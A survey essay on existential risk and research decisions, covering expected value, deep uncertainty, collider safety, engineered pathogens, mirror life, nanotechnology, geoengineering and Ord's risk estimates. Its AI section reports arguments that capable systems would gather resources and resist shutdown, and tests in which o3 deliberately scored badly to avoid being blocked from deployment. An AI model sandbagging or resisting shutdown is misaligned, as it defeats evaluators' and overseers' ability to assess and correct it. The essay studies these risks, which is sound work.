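# Existential and Long-Range Technological Risk, and How Probabilistic Reasoning Should Guide Research Choices

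## What existential risk is and where research choices enter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Until the mid-twentieth century, the only serious existential risks were natural, chiefly the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. Most of the hazards that now worry specialists come from technology: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence, and some machines not yet built. These technologies start as research, so the people who choose, fund and review research have some influence over the danger. They often have to use that influence before anyone knows how large the danger is, or whether it exists.

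Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State faced a choice of this kind in 1999. Its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at a higher total energy than any existing accelerator, and physicists wanted the results for basic science. People asked in letters and newspaper articles whether the machine might destroy the planet. The scenario that got most attention involved a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) lists five conditions for such a disaster: stable strange matter exists, negatively charged lumps of it hold together, the collider makes one, the lump survives the collisions that slow it down, and it then fuses with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth. Physicists generally find the theoretical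 case against the first three convincing. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, points out that a strangelet that decays quickly or carries positive charge would be harmless.

Before the experiments went ahead, a committee of physicists examined the question for the laboratory. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) judged the disaster mechanisms "firmly excluded" by established physics and saw no reason for delay. They declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable. A second group used the observed rate of stellar explosions to derive an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right, but considers the bound by itself far too high to reassure anyone.

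### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities it hit but leave humanity's long-term prospects intact.

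Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition to refer to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development. Both adjectives matter. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The goal therefore cannot be to avoid extinction altogether. It also would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into some other intelligent and sentient species.

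Defining existential risk only as the risk of extinction is also too narrow. Greaves gives three cases in which people survive but most of the future's value is lost: a war or pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns; a totalitarian regime uses technology to take permanent control of the world; or extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Nobody living through such an event could be sure the loss was permanent. A world dictatorship, for example, might fall after sixty years. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on the loss of *expected* value, which people can judge at the time. Some people doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad, because they give great weight to suffering or to the harm humans do to other species. Greaves thinks even they have a use for a term that covers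 permanent tyranny.

American law defines existential risk narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The definition is in a passage that Congress added to Title 6 of the U.S. Code in December 2022, which classes anything else that could set back civilisation worldwide as a "global catastrophic risk". The Department of Homeland Security would therefore class an unshakeable world dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, as only a global one.

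A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. The threshold is a convention, and forecasters often set it at 10% of the population killed within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses about 10%, but counts people affected rather than killed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts at several million deaths. The Second World War easily passed that threshold but killed well under 10% of humanity. Readers comparing two probabilities of "catastrophe" should first check which threshold each uses.

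Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on more than the number of deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between biological survival, the capacity for civilisation, and people's meaningful influence over their own affairs. A plague could kill half of humanity and leave the survivors able to rebuild. A permanent loss of control to machines or tyrants might be worse by Bostrom's definition, even if it killed far fewer people.

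### Credence and frequency

A figure such as 2 in 100 million for the end of the world cannot be an observed frequency, which is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes two well-known problems with treating probability as only a frequency. The problem of the single case is that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The reference class problem is that a frequency depends on the group in which one counts. A man's chance of living to 80 is different among males, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the frequencies alone don't determine which group is the right one.

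RHIC posed both difficulties. Nobody had operated it before. An analyst could compare it with earlier accelerators, which were all harmless but weaker, or with the natural collisions that cosmic rays have caused on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. The second set of collisions is far larger, but using it requires assumptions about how fast the products of each kind of collision move and how they interact with nuclei.

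The alternative is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The classic way to measure a credence is by betting. If someone thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, their credence in rain is 20%. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the modern version uses the price a person would consider fair, whether or not they actually bet.

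Credences must follow the rules of probability, because anyone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But two people can both follow these rules while giving a disaster credences as different as 2% and one in a billion, and we can't tell from consistency alone which of them has read the evidence better.

Bostrom argues that decisions must still rest on credences, and gives the example of the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding could not fully rule it out. On this view, risk is relative to what people know, so research can remove a risk by improving their knowledge, without changing anything else in the world. But a badly informed person could also create a "risk"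 by worrying, so a credence is worth acting on only to the extent that evidence supports it.

### Expected value

Expected value combines credences with stakes. List the possible outcomes of an act, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

$$EV = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

Suppose an experiment has a 98% chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Its expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so on these numbers the laboratory should not run the experiment, even though it would very likely go well.

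The expected value changes sign when the chance of harm is 10 in 1,010, just under 1%. A physicist who puts the chance at 0.5% gets 9.95 − 5 = +4.95 and goes ahead. A difference of one and a half percentage points is therefore enough to turn a refusal into an approval, and no one has observed frequencies from which to estimate the chance.

How good or bad each outcome is matters as much as how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the walker values a dry walk with the umbrella at 5, a soaking at 0 and a dry walk without it at 10, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving it now scores higher, at 4.4 to 4. In the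 laboratory's case, everyone may agree that the disaster is by far the worst outcome and still disagree about whether to run the experiment. With a loss of 400 instead of 1,000, the experiment's expected value is +1.8.

Kent applied the same arithmetic to Brookhaven. Multiplying a probability of 2 in 100 million by the roughly six billion people then alive gives an expected 120 deaths. This was the most that the bound allowed, not a forecast. Kent doubts that any government would have authorised the collider had it been certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a society averse to risk should regard the small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent is right, at least about the upper limit, because whether a tiny probability is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome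 would be.

One common defence of expected value is that people who follow it do well over many decisions. This defence is weak when a single loss would end the series. Other defences do not depend on repetition because they rest on what consistent preferences require. Expected utility, which measures outcomes by how strongly one prefers them, remains the prevailing theory of rational choice. However, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes four standing challenges to it: infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

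### Deep uncertainty

The parties in the worked example had numbers, but under deep uncertainty the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The term is used mainly in policy analysis, especially at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes what goes wrong when analysts make a best prediction and then look for the best response to it. Either the parties argue over the prediction and decide nothing, or they trust it and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

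A mundane example is the US Congress's decision in 2007 on whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on whether a later Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that a later Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would lose money. Almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion.

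The risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is harder to estimate. Insurers had at least some past attacks to study, and past events bring people's credences closer together. Without such events, each person's starting assumptions keep their full weight. Nor can anyone test a model of human extinction against an actual case. Bostrom points out that societies have usually learned to manage fires, epidemics and accidents by trial and error, which doesn't work when they can't recover from the first error. Asteroids are a partial exception, because small impacts help astronomers estimate the rate of large ones. The parties may also disagree about the size of the loss, especially about whether to count the generations who would never live, which can multiply the stakes many times. Some analysts respond by looking for robust options, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures.

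### The choices, and who makes them

Deciding whether to take a risk involves several decisions. The first is whether to do a piece of research at all. The second is the order in which to do things. Kent suggests that Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments before it used the collider at full power, which would have preserved the scientific benefits and almost certainly lowered the upper bound on the risk. The third is pace, because a field may be worth pursuing and still be safer if it advances slowly enough for vaccines, defences or regulations to keep up. The fourth is how much to spend on protection. This is the only one of these decisions that someone with no control over the dangerous work can make; for example, a government that cannot stop a foreign laboratory can still stockpile medicines.

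Different people make these decisions. At Brookhaven, physicists and administrators set the safety standard, and Kent objects that neither the public nor professional risk analysts took part. American policy on biology now divides the responsibility among more groups. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the federal office for health emergencies, describes rules the White House approved on July 20, 2026. They bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that could give a biological agent more harmful properties, with serious consequences for society. Researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies must each review a project and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories, and an independent body will provide a further check. A week later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk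 Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency worked out how to apply the rules.

One reason to involve outsiders is that the person who decides seldom bears the whole loss. In the earlier example, an experiment had a benefit of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a 2% chance of harm. If a tenth of the loss would fall on the laboratory and the rest on strangers, the expected value for the laboratory is 9.8 − 2 = +7.8. The laboratory has calculated correctly and goes ahead, even though the expected value for the world is −10.2. Economists call the loss that falls on others an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the same problem among AI companies, which have the least incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and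 which may fall behind faster rivals if they are careful.

Self-interest does not close the gap even when the decision-maker would perish too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which a failure ruins both. Let *I* be the cost of the project, *D* the cost of ruin to each developer and π the probability that all goes well. In the winner-takes-all case, the leader will deploy the system once the prize exceeds the first of these thresholds, whereas a planner who counted both developers would wait for the second:

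$$V_{\text{private}} = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi} \qquad V_{\text{social}} = \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.9, the thresholds are about 12 and 23. If the prize is between them, even a developer that accounts for its own destruction moves too early. The model has only two parties, and applying the same logic to everyone on Earth would make the second threshold far higher.

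Research on dangerous pathogens is a practical example of the problem. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, argue that the usual laboratory safety tools suit accidents that stay local, but that even a very low probability of a pandemic may be unacceptable. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, proposed two ways to make sponsors account for harm to others. The first would hold them strictly liable for any damage and require insurance as part of the grant. The second would have a central body assess the risk and charge for the expected cost in advance. Under either proposal, funders would not have to compare risks and benefits directly, which had already proved difficult. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, an evaluation sponsored by the US government after the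 dispute over H5N1 influenza experiments quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only in words. Liability would not work for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or pay. Charging in advance avoids that problem, provided someone can defensibly estimate the probability.

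## Which future technologies are held to be capable of global catastrophe

Most technologies cannot cause a global catastrophe. A dam can burst and a chemical plant can poison a city, but the damage is confined to the surrounding region, and rescuers can come from outside. The technologies that specialists list as possible causes of such catastrophes have at least one feature that makes the damage harder to confine.

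Some of these technologies copy themselves or spread. A released microbe can multiply, unlike a bomb, which is used up when it explodes. Some have irreversible effects, so people could not correct a first mistake. Advanced AI might act on its own and work around attempts to stop it. Attack may also be easier than defence. Bostrom argued in 2002 that destructive, microscopic self-replicating robots looked considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so everyone would probably be exposed for a period.

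Finally, a small group may be enough to cause the harm. Making nuclear weapons takes rare isotopes and large plants, which inspectors can look for, but a biology laboratory is small and looks like any other. Numbers matter here because very few people want to kill everyone. If each of *N* people with the means has an independent chance *p* of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of them tries is

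$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly chance is 0.1% with a thousand capable people and 63% with a million. Nobody knows the value of *p*, and many attempts would fail. But the formula shows why specialists worry when a dangerous technique gets cheaper and easier, even if it gets no more destructive.

Nuclear weapons, the existing technology to compare the others with, have only some of these features. They do not reproduce, and only states have built them, but no country can reliably stop a large attack. The explosions would destroy the target cities, and smoke from the fires might then block sunlight and ruin harvests far away, an effect called nuclear winter. Bostrom notes that the climatic effects are poorly understood and that survivors might be unable to rebuild. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who surveyed existential risks in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, thinks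 extinction unlikely. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. Nuclear war could therefore clearly cause a global catastrophe, but it is doubtful that it could cause an existential one.

### Advanced AI

The danger that gets the most attention is loss of control over AI systems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it hard to specify what they want, so a system may pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If AI systems can also improve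 themselves, their abilities may quickly exceed those of the people supervising them, who may notice the mistake too late to correct it. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that an AI system need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. It also makes a point that popular accounts often skip, that an argument that AI could cause a disaster does not establish that it could cause extinction. Because people live in many different places and can adapt, anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and rebuilding would all fail.

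People could also misuse AI that works exactly as intended, for example to make biological or chemical weapons. Ord regards this as a faster version of an existing trend, since new techniques in biology already spread quickly to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. In the formula above, AI raises *N*.

A third possibility is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people could no longer take them back. This could happen without any single disaster, and people might even be rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts this loss as existential only if it becomes permanent, because delegation is harmless while people can still replace or overrule the systems.

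AI agents can already carry out long tasks, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which agents acted autonomously and maliciously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged early in the year that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, but AI has advanced quickly since then.

Some of the people most worried about AI helped create it. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 25%. Hinton says that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

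A common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for some critics' suggestion that such talk caused the boom in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The objection about distraction concerns how society should divide its attention, so it could be correct even if the danger were real.

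A better reason for doubt is that the path to catastrophe is long and people would have many chances to intervene. This is less reassuring if they would not recognise the danger. In the podcast interview *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), Ord describes Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o3 model. When the testers told the model that scoring too high would prevent its deployment, it sometimes deliberately did badly. Such tests are less useful if the system can tell that it is being tested. Ord still thinks AI might stall before it reaches the necessary abilities, or that making it safe might be fairly easy.

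### Engineered pathogens

Infectious disease has already destroyed whole societies. The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of all Europeans, according to *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and diseases from Europe may have killed as much as 90% of the population of the Americas. Humanity survived both. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps the pathogen spread. A person designing a weapon is not limited in this way. This is the main reason Ord gives for rating the existential risk from engineered pandemics about 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones.

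A dangerous pathogen could come from a military programme, a cult or terrorist group, or well-meaning scientists. Around 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every infected animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom was as troubled by the work's quick publication in the open scientific literature. Pathogens can also escape from laboratories by accident, as foot-and-mouth virus did in 2007 through a badly maintained pipe at a British research site. It escaped again two weeks after the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence.

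In the 2020 interview, Ord said that little of the *existential* risk came from gain-of-function research, because it would still be hard for an enhanced natural virus to kill everybody. In the 2024 talk, he called such research one of the most worrying sources of "extreme pandemics". Both statements can be true if an extreme pandemic can kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover. A funder deciding whether to support this research should probably care about both extinction and pandemics that humanity would survive.

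The tools for altering pathogens exist in December 2026 and are getting cheaper, though no known pathogen could end civilisation. The American funding rules described earlier show that governments take the danger seriously. The strongest reason for doubt is the difficulty of causing extinction, since a disease would have to reach isolated populations and overcome every defence. The groups most likely to want this have far fewer resources than an army, and an army has little reason to kill its own country's people. Defences have also improved. Vaccines had typically taken many years to develop, but several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year. Ord is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before people fell ill. These measures work against a wide range of diseases and do not help attackers.

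### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, a property called chirality. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. DNA, RNA and their sugars are right-handed, and proteins are left-handed. Biological molecules usually have to fit together to interact, and a molecule that fits one form usually does not fit its mirror image. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of an American scientific workshop, explains that the enzymes that copy and break down ordinary DNA do not work on its mirror image.

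A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from molecules with the reverse of their natural handedness. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could do harm. Immune systems might fail to detect it, allowing it to multiply inside people, animals and plants and kill them. Outdoors, the predators and infections that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it, allowing it to spread through soil and water. Most food would have the wrong handedness for it, but some bacteria live on simple molecules that have no handedness, and mirror versions of these bacteria could presumably do the same. The danger would come from the bacterium's chemistry, so nobody would have to design it to be virulent.

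Mirror life does not exist, though scientists have made mirror versions of some of its components, and a few laboratories named a mirror cell as a goal. Kalra and colleagues cite expert estimates that it could be created within a few decades. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries described the dangers in the journal *Science*, and their article started a campaign to prevent anyone from making mirror life. Kalra and colleagues argue that action has to come before the first successful experiment, because containment might become impossible at that point.

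Speakers at the September 2025 National Academies workshop disagreed about much of this, and their opinions on how the immune system would respond to mirror bacteria varied widely. Nobody could say whether the bacteria would survive in nature, where they would compete with organisms that have had billions of years to adapt. Some mirror-image amino acids and sugars already occur naturally, so living things have had some exposure to them. Building even an ordinary cell from scratch remains a major technical challenge, and natural barriers may prevent anyone from building a mirror one.

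These doubts are hard to settle because the most direct test would create the hazard. Researchers can safely learn something from individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, for example by measuring how animals' immune systems react to them. Speakers at the workshop saw few risks in these molecules and considerable benefits, including medicines that the body breaks down more slowly. It therefore makes sense to consider mirror molecules and mirror cells separately.

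### Molecular manufacturing

In 2002 Bostrom considered the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology the most likely cause of sudden human extinction. He meant molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects with atomic precision. Mature versions might produce bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. A malicious person could release them to consume or poison the biosphere, or to block out sunlight.

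Cheap production would be dangerous even if the machines never copied themselves. Two rival states could build enormous arsenals very quickly, and each would have reason to strike before the other got ahead. Small groups might be able to make weapons that today only a state can produce.

Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory or a self-copying nanorobot, and it is not clear that anyone can. The molecular machines in living cells can reproduce, but only in water and with a limited range of materials. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that mechanical "fingers" made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to put other atoms in place one at a time. Bostrom pointed out that careful engineers could guard against accidents by leaving out self-replication or making the robots depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature.

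Specialists' concern about nanotechnology has faded. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* reports a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute in which respondents estimated a 5% chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause extinction before 2100, and the same chance for superintelligent AI. Ord's table, published twelve years later, has no separate row for nanotechnology.

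### Deliberate climate intervention

Geoengineering differs from the other technologies because people would use it to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions it only as a hope in case global warming starts to run away. The most discussed method is to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

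The reflective particles used in stratospheric geoengineering fall out within a couple of years, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A programme offsetting several degrees of warming would therefore have to continue without a long break. If it stopped, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. In 2013 the risk researcher Seth Baum and two co-authors described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic ends the programme and the survivors face sudden heating. Countries might also fight over the programme, since it would change rainfall differently from place to place and one large state could probably afford to run it alone.

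No one has yet carried out climate intervention on a scale that changes the world's temperature. The worst scenario is doubtful mainly because a short interruption would do little damage. If one operator stopped flying the aircraft that maintain the cooling, another could take over within months, before much of the warming returned. Only a collapse that left nobody able to fly them for years would cause the full shock of rapid warming. Climate intervention could make another disaster much worse, but it is unlikely to cause extinction by itself.

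### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing in advance which are dangerous. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it", as quoted in the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and people have no way of putting a ball back.

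According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, there is no effective global government, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary, defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore concerns global catastrophe, and a world could be vulnerable in this sense without facing extinction.

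Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In the first, "easy nukes", individuals can cause mass destruction, as they could have if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In the second, powerful states have an incentive to use a devastating weapon, perhaps because whoever strikes first would win. In the third, millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as they would by emitting greenhouse gases if the climate were far more sensitive. In the fourth, a technology has a hidden flaw that destroys its inventors, as people feared the collider at Brookhaven would.

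The dispute is mostly about the remedy for easy nukes. If any one of a million people could destroy a city, punishing the culprit afterwards would not be enough, and the police would have to stop every attempt. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom as writing that civilisation would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for a general capacity to deal with such inventions, in some cases before they existed. The essay accepts that Bostrom's urn of possible inventions may contain black balls, but rejects surveillance as the remedy. One reader replied that the disagreement with Bostrom was smaller than it looked, because a black ball is by definition something that destroys civilisation unless someone prevents its use.

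The reply is logically correct, but it does not show that the surveillance would make people safer. A government able to watch everyone all the time could also make itself impossible to remove. Bostrom's own 2002 paper lists a misguided world government among existential catastrophes and names advanced surveillance as one thing that could make it permanent. The remedy for one hazard would increase another, and nobody knows which is more likely. Surveillance would also do little about hidden flaws, since the observers would see only respectable scientists doing approved work. Heavy policing might also create some of the violent extremists it was meant to catch.

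Narrower options include having companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders and having governments fund defences before anyone needs them. These measures require someone to know roughly where the danger lies. Bostrom's argument is strongest for inventions that take everyone by surprise, but it is also hardest to say what the observers should look for in those cases.

### Bostrom's list and Ord's table

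Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential catastrophes into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches" people survive but never reach their potential, in "shrieks" they reach only a narrow and undesirable part of it, and in "whimpers" the things they value slowly disappear. He ranked the bangs by probability, without giving figures, and offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion.

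Ord's 2020 table gives the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord read out or confirmed most of the figures in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. The rest are in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), a commentary by the researcher MichaelA. The two scales differ because Bostrom ranked causes of extinction, while Ord also counted permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

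| Hazard | Bostrom's rank among "bangs", 2002 | Ord's estimate for the next century, 2020 | Direction in Ord's 2024 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 4 | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 5 | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 7 (unforeseen risks of any kind) | 1 in 30 | Not discussed |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 (nanotechnology, deliberate), 6 (nanotechnology, accidental), 8 (physics experiments) | 1 in 50 | Not discussed |
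| Nuclear war | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 11 (runaway warming) | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | Not a "bang" | 1 in 1,000 | Not discussed |
| Natural pandemics | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | Not given separately |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Left out as too unlikely | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed |
| Asteroid or comet | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not discussed |
| Stellar explosion | Left out as too unlikely | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Not discussed |
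| All hazards together | No figure | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

The third risk in Bostrom's ranking is that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Ord's table does not list this risk.

Ord's separate estimates add up to about 19%. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, which is close enough to 1 in 6 given how roughly Ord rounded. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Almost all of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and two largely unspecified categories, so the best-understood hazards contribute very little.

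Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 takes into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce these risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which gives 10%.

Ord says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA is right that even this range is surprisingly narrow, at least for hazards with no track record. It is also unclear what the 1 in 10 figure for AI covers. Ord mainly discusses a system that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future". If the figure excludes the last two, Ord's overall estimate of the danger from AI should be higher.

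Nanotechnology changed most between the two lists, falling from first place to share a 1 in 50 chance with dystopias, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Climate change moved up. Ord had expected to show that it could hardly be an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. A *Nature* paper indicated that carbon dioxide alone could not turn the Earth into another Venus, but scientists were less sure about a milder process that might still add about 40 °C.

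By 2024 Ord thought the climate risk had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Human action was partly responsible for the first change, while the second only showed that the danger had been smaller all along. A comment on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* objected that the same UN climate panel now expected serious harm at lower temperatures, which cancels some of the improvement.

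The nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. The low estimate for nuclear war depended partly on the current size of stockpiles, which Ord expected to grow. That estimate also leaves out the indirect effects of conflict. Ord believes that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to total existential risk over the century, because countries at war take risks with other technologies as well. This is at least ten times the figure for nuclear war in the table.

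On pandemics, Ord weighed faster vaccine development against weak spending on preparedness and AI's growing usefulness to attackers. On AI, governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had started to race each other. Ord also thought language models were less dangerous in one respect than earlier game-playing systems, because they did not pursue goals of their own. That advantage had shrunk by November 2025, when Ord recorded *#131 Toby Ord*, because developers were again training their models with reinforcement learning, which made them behave more like agents.

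Ord published no new probabilities in 2024, saying that the old ones were very rough and that none had changed enough to need updating. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that AI capable of taking over the world had an even chance of arriving by 2038, and that AI improving itself would probably not cause a sudden explosion of intelligence. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence because he thinks humanity has not established that creating it would be safe or legitimate.

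## Why some hold that research should be judged by its long-run effects

How much a funder should give up to reduce a risk depends on both its probability, such as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, and how bad the catastrophe would be. How bad it would be depends enormously on whether people who do not yet exist count. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it would also prevent all later generations from living.

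Strong longtermism holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones with the best effects on the far future. On this view, a small increase in the chance of extinction could outweigh all the good a research project would do this century.

### The argument from the size of the future

The argument has three premises, the first of which is that future people count. Most people accept a modest version of this premise, under which it is wrong to bury waste that will poison someone 300 years from now. The argument about extinction needs a stronger version, that it is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.

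The second premise is that there could be very many future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, estimated that about 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity stays at its present size and lasts ten million years, a typical time for a successful species. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what would happen if people settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at a time if ten billion lived around each star. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would be nearer 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom's larger numbers depend on technology that nobody has, but the argument works almost as well with Sagan's estimate.

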